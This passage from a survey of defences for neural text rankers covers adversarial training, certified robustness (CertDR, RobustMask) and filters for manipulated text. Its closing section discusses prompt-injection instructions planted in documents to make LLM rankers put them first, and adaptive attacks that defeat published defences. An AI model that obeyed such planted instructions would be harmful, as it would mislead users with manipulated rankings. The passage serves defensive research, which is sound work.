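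It's less clear what APR protects against, because resistance to $\Delta$ is only weak evidence of resistance to fake profiles. An attacker with fake accounts can't add a chosen $\Delta$ to the model. Fake clicks shift the vectors during training, usually to promote one item, while $\Delta$ is chosen to reverse as many users' preferences as possible. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) makes the test harder by computing $\Delta$ in several gradient steps instead of one, but still adds it directly to the vectors.

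### Regularisation

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* that strengthening ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes linear rankers more robust. They also conjectured that lower variance makes any ranking function more robust, and their data from ranking competitions supported this for a linear ranker (RankSVM) and for LambdaMART.

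A linear ranker scores a document with features $x$ as $w\cdot x$. An edit that moves the features by at most $\epsilon$ can raise the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|$, so it can't close a gap of $m$ if $\epsilon<m/\|w\|$. Halving every weight doesn't change this threshold, because it halves the gap too. Regularisation raises the threshold when it shrinks $\|w\|$ proportionally more than the gap, for instance by making the ranker rely on several features instead of one that a page owner can easily inflate.

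### Asking the ranker to keep its own order

*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a listwise signal for defence. Its method, PIAT, trains against the synonym attack PRADA.

Liu and colleagues divide a ranker's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of documents in the wrong position before any attack. The boundary error is the share in the right position that an allowed edit could move across the ranker's decision boundary. Human labels cover too few documents to measure the boundary error directly, but they prove that it can't exceed the share of documents whose position an allowed edit can change. Reducing that share needs no labels, because the ranker's order on clean text can serve as the reference.

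PIAT therefore combines two losses:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first is ordinary training on labelled documents. The second compares the ranker's output for a clean list with its output after PRADA has edited some of the documents. One version measures the KL divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions, between the softmax scores before and after the attack. The other two adapt ListNet and ListMLE. The ListMLE version is

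$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log P\big(\text{clean order}\mid\text{scores after the attack}\big)$$

Liu and colleagues worried that KL divergence would be too lenient when one document jumps from the bottom to the top and the rest keep their relative order. In a small example that supports this concern, an attack raises document C's score from 0 to 3 while A and B stay at 2 and 1. KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.73, while the ListMLE loss rises by 2.81.

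The table shows the results for a BERT reranker on MS MARCO passages. Reciprocal rank is again multiplied by 100, and an attack counts as successful if the edited document rises in the ranking at all.

| Training | Reciprocal rank, clean | Reciprocal rank, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.31 | 32.25 | 92.1% |
| Random synonyms added | 37.05 | 33.15 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.43 | 34.51 | 55.1% |
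| PIAT, KL divergence | 38.60 | 36.86 | 41.2% |
| PIAT, ListNet | 38.92 | 37.28 | 36.1% |
| PIAT, ListMLE | 39.10 | 37.05 | 38.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 0.9 points, while all three versions of PIAT slightly improve it. The same happened with the two other neural rankers in the study. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra learning from unlabelled documents.

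The drop in attack success from 55.1% to 36.1% doesn't show that lists are a better defensive signal than pairs, because the training target also differs. Ordinary adversarial training trains the ranker to match human labels on attacked text, while PIAT trains it to be consistent with its own predictions. The study didn't test this self-consistency on one pair or one document at a time. All three versions of PIAT compute their loss over the whole list, so the 5-point gap between KL divergence and ListNet reflects how each loss treats the list.

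Liu and colleagues tested PIAT only on the kind of attack it trains on, which they acknowledge as a limitation. More than a third of the edited documents still rose in the rankings.

### Trying a trained defence on other attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, a paper on certified defences, include the missing test as a baseline. They trained one BERT ranker on perturbed word vectors and another on documents with PAT triggers, then attacked both in four ways. The table gives attack success rates on TREC 2019 for entering the top ten. (The paper labels these figures "defense success", but its discussion treats them as attack success.)

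| Ranker | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained on perturbed vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on PAT triggers | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |

Training on PAT triggers hardly helps against PAT. It helps far more against keyword stuffing and PRADA, although the training included neither. One reason may be that PAT rarely succeeded even without this defence, so its success rate could not fall much. Training on perturbed word vectors halves PRADA's success rate but makes semantic collisions more successful, except when the goal is to reach the top 20, where their success rate falls slightly from 70.7% to 68.3%.

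The percentages are consistent with only 41 or 42 attempts per cell, so a difference of 2.4 points would be one document, but the large differences are still informative. Protection against one attack can extend to others, but it is hard to predict which ones from the attack used in training. Training on perturbed vectors also lowered nDCG@10 on clean text from 71.0 to 66.8.

### A guarantee against synonyms

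A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, whereas tests can show only that known attacks fail. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certified defence for neural text rankers, CertDR. It covers attacks that replace words with synonyms from a list the defender knows.

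CertDR first smooths the ranker. It makes many copies of a document $d$, replacing each word with a random choice from a set of its nearest synonyms, and averages the ranker's scores over the copies. The average, $\bar f(q,d)$, lies between 0 and 1 and becomes the document's new score.

It then bounds how much an edit can raise that average. A word and its synonym have overlapping synonym sets, so the edited document $d'$ produces many of the same random copies as the original. If 80% of the possible copies are the same, the edit can affect only the other 20%, and the average can rise by at most 0.2. Writing $o_w$ for the smallest overlap between a word's set and the set of any of its synonyms, and allowing the attacker to replace every word, the bound is

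$$\bar f(q,d')\le\bar f(q,d)+o_d,\qquad o_d=1-\prod_{w\in d}o_w$$

The last step compares the scores of the documents at positions $K$ and $K+1$. If the gap is larger than the largest $o_d$ of any document below position $K$, no synonym attack can bring any of those documents into the top $K$.

The bound weakens quickly as passages get longer. If every word in a 58-word passage has an overlap of 99%, $o_d$ is 0.44, and few adjacent results have scores that far apart. CertDR estimates the averages from 1,000 copies, so it must also allow for sampling error.

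Wu and colleagues could certify the top result for 15.5% of 200 queries on long documents and 14.0% on short passages. They could certify the top ten for 3.0% and 9.5%, respectively. The guarantee also depends on the gap between the last result it covers and the next one. On passages, they could certify the top five for 15.0% of queries but the top four for only 7.5%, because the fifth passage was often close behind the fourth.

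This protection reduces ranking quality. On long documents, smoothing lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 44.28 to 36.35. Without extra training on randomly altered text, it would have fallen to 22.59.

Wu and colleagues also report that PRADA succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against CertDR on long documents, compared with 57.0% against a ranker trained on random synonyms. But the CertDR figure covers only the six queries (3.0% of 200) that had a certificate, and these were presumably among the easiest to defend. An attack can succeed on a certified query because any rise in rank counts as success, while the certificate rules out only entry into the top ten.

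### Masking words instead of replacing them

RobustMask drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The attacker may replace up to $R$ of the document's $T$ words with anything.

The defender replaces a random share of the document's words with BERT's pretraining mask token, leaving $k$ words visible. The ranker scores many such copies, and the average of these scores becomes the document's score $g(x)$. Liu and colleagues call this voting, and they first train the ranker on masked pairs of documents so that it can score text with hidden words.

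If the mask happens to hide every word that the attacker changed, the copy is identical to a copy of the original. The share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{T-R}{k}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

Only those copies can raise the average. If $\beta$ is the average score of the affected copies of the edited document $x'$, then

$$g(x')-g(x)\le\beta\,\Delta$$

The defender can certify the top $K$ when the document at position $K$ leads the next one by at least $\beta\Delta$. (The printed theorem also multiplies by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, which the proof doesn't support. For a 60-word passage with six visible words, this would divide the required lead by 50 million and certify almost anything. The reported rates are well below 100%, so the experiments presumably used the correct bound.)

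When an attacker changes three words of a 60-word passage, $\Delta$ is 0.98 with 30% of the words masked, 0.79 with 60% and 0.28 with 90%. Masking more words therefore lets a certificate cover more changed words. But it also makes relevance harder to judge, and Liu and colleagues could certify fewer queries as they masked more.

RobustMask reports certifying the top ten for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. It also reports certifying more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of the text. The 58% and 9.5% figures are not directly comparable, because CertDR's guarantee covers an attacker who can change every word but only to a listed synonym, while RobustMask's covers any replacement but only for a limited number of words.

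A more serious problem is that $\beta$ depends on what the attacker writes, which the defender can't know in advance. Liu and colleagues estimate it by picking random positions as if an attacker had changed them and scoring masked copies of the document they have. A real attacker would choose words that score much higher. The safe choice is the highest possible score, $\beta=1$, and earlier work on images used this value.

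Suppose the tenth passage has an average score of 0.70 and the eleventh 0.40, a lead of 0.30, and the estimate of $\beta$ is 0.40. With 90% masking and six changed words out of 60, $\Delta$ is 0.48. The estimated bound requires a lead of 0.19, so the certificate is granted. With $\beta=1$, the required lead is 0.48 and the certificate fails. Some of the reported certificates therefore estimate robustness without proving it.

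Masking reduces clean accuracy much less than CertDR does. On MS MARCO passages, mean reciprocal rank fell from 34.3 to 34.1 with 60% masking, compared with 31.9 for CertDR on the same ranker. The extra computation is a larger concern, because reranking 100 candidates with 100 copies each takes 10,000 scores instead of 100. The reported experiments used averages over 50 to 200 copies.

RobustMask also did well in ordinary tests. These figures use the same attacks and measure as the table for the adversarially trained rankers, with edits limited to 5% of the text.

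| Share of words masked (BERT) | Keyword stuffing | Semantic collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

With 90% masking, RobustMask resists all four attacks better than both adversarially trained rankers and the ranker trained on none of the attacks. With 30% masking, it does worse than the PAT-trained ranker on keyword stuffing and PRADA, so the claim that adversarial training can't match RobustMask holds only for heavier masking. On BGE, a ranker that compares vectors, 90% masking reduced every attack's success rate to 0%. That result is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the masked BGE ranker's accuracy on unattacked documents, and a ranker that ignored the text altogether would also resist every attack.

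### What the certificates leave out

Both certificates protect the boundary between positions $K$ and $K+1$, so documents below it will stay below it even if their owners all edit them at once. They don't protect the order inside the top $K$, so a page in tenth place may still climb to first. They also don't cover changes to the query or a rival's edits to a page already in the top $K$.

The certificates also count replaced words position by position, but many attacks insert text. Adding one word at the start of a passage moves every later word along by one place, so the proof treats nearly the whole passage as changed. RobustMask tests keyword stuffing, collisions and PAT by inserting text at the start and cutting the same amount from the end. The paper describes this as word replacement, but it shifts all the words in between. The low success rates for those three attacks are useful test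 results, but the certificate doesn't explain them.

A 5% limit allows about three changed words in a typical MS MARCO passage, while CRAFT adds about 20. The RobustMask paper doesn't test CRAFT or the sentence-writing attacks IDEM and EMPRA.

### Filtering out suspicious text

A search engine can also remove pages that look manipulated, without changing the ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues tested attacked passages with several checks for manipulation. One is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Another is a classifier trained to recognise well-formed English, which scores acceptability from 0 to 1. The table shows averages on MS MARCO.

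| Text | Perplexity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| Brittle-BERT | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| PAT | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| AttChain | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| IDEM | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT, Qwen | 44.8 | 0.7 |
| CRAFT, Llama | 42.5 | 0.8 |

When Bigdeli and colleagues used the acceptability classifier as a filter, only 4% of Brittle-BERT's passages passed. This is a success for filtering, because Brittle-BERT is otherwise a strong attack that transfers well between rankers. Passages from the Llama version of CRAFT passed most often, and those from EMPRA and AttChain passed much less often than CRAFT's.

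Perplexity filters are ineffective against newer attacks such as IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT. These attacks produce passages with lower average perplexity than the originals, so a strict threshold would remove unaltered pages first. EMPRA's text has the lowest perplexity in the table but a below-average acceptability score, which suggests that perplexity and acceptability checks detect different faults.

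A term-based spam filter gave a similar ranking of the attacks. It flagged EMPRA and AttChain more often than IDEM, and flagged CRAFT about as rarely as the original passages. The test used only 100 passages per attack and only thresholds that did not flag too many originals.

False alarms are a problem for filters in general, because most pages are legitimate. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an attack. A filter that caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate pages would remove about 52 legitimate pages for every manipulated one.

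A developer can instead train a detector on examples of attacks. Chen, He and colleagues, who also developed IDEM, tried this in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023). Their classifier worked well on the attacks it was trained on and poorly on others. They also warn against showing the classifier the query, because it may learn to recognise relevance and throw out good results. Attackers have the advantage, since they can include a fluency score in their search, as PAT and IDEM already do.

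### Instructions aimed at language models

An injected instruction to rank a marked document first can be fluent English, so a fluency filter is unlikely to reject it. The papers on PIAT, CertDR and RobustMask don't test injected instructions.

Random masking might help, because an instruction needs most of its words to make sense. If a defender masks 60% of the words, a five-word marker survives intact in only about 1% of the masked copies. But a language model that ranks a whole list returns an order, not a score for each document, so the defender would have to run the full prompt many times and average the positions. The proof would not apply either, since an instruction in one document can change how the model treats the others.

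General defences against prompt injection are meant to separate the developer's instructions from untrusted text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes transforming the untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between its words, and telling the model not to obey any instructions in the transformed text. This reduced the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2% in the paper's experiments. A ranker's candidate documents could be marked in the same way.

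Such figures may not hold once attackers know about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. These experiments don't involve ranking, but the same concern applies to tests that use the two injections from *The Ranking Blind Spot*, because their wording is fixed. A ranker that resists them, as Flan-T5 does, may still fail against an attacker who rewrites them after each failed attempt.

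Separating instructions from documents would also not protect against false claims like those in the *SIREN* experiments. The recommender would have to check a page's claims against another source to catch them.
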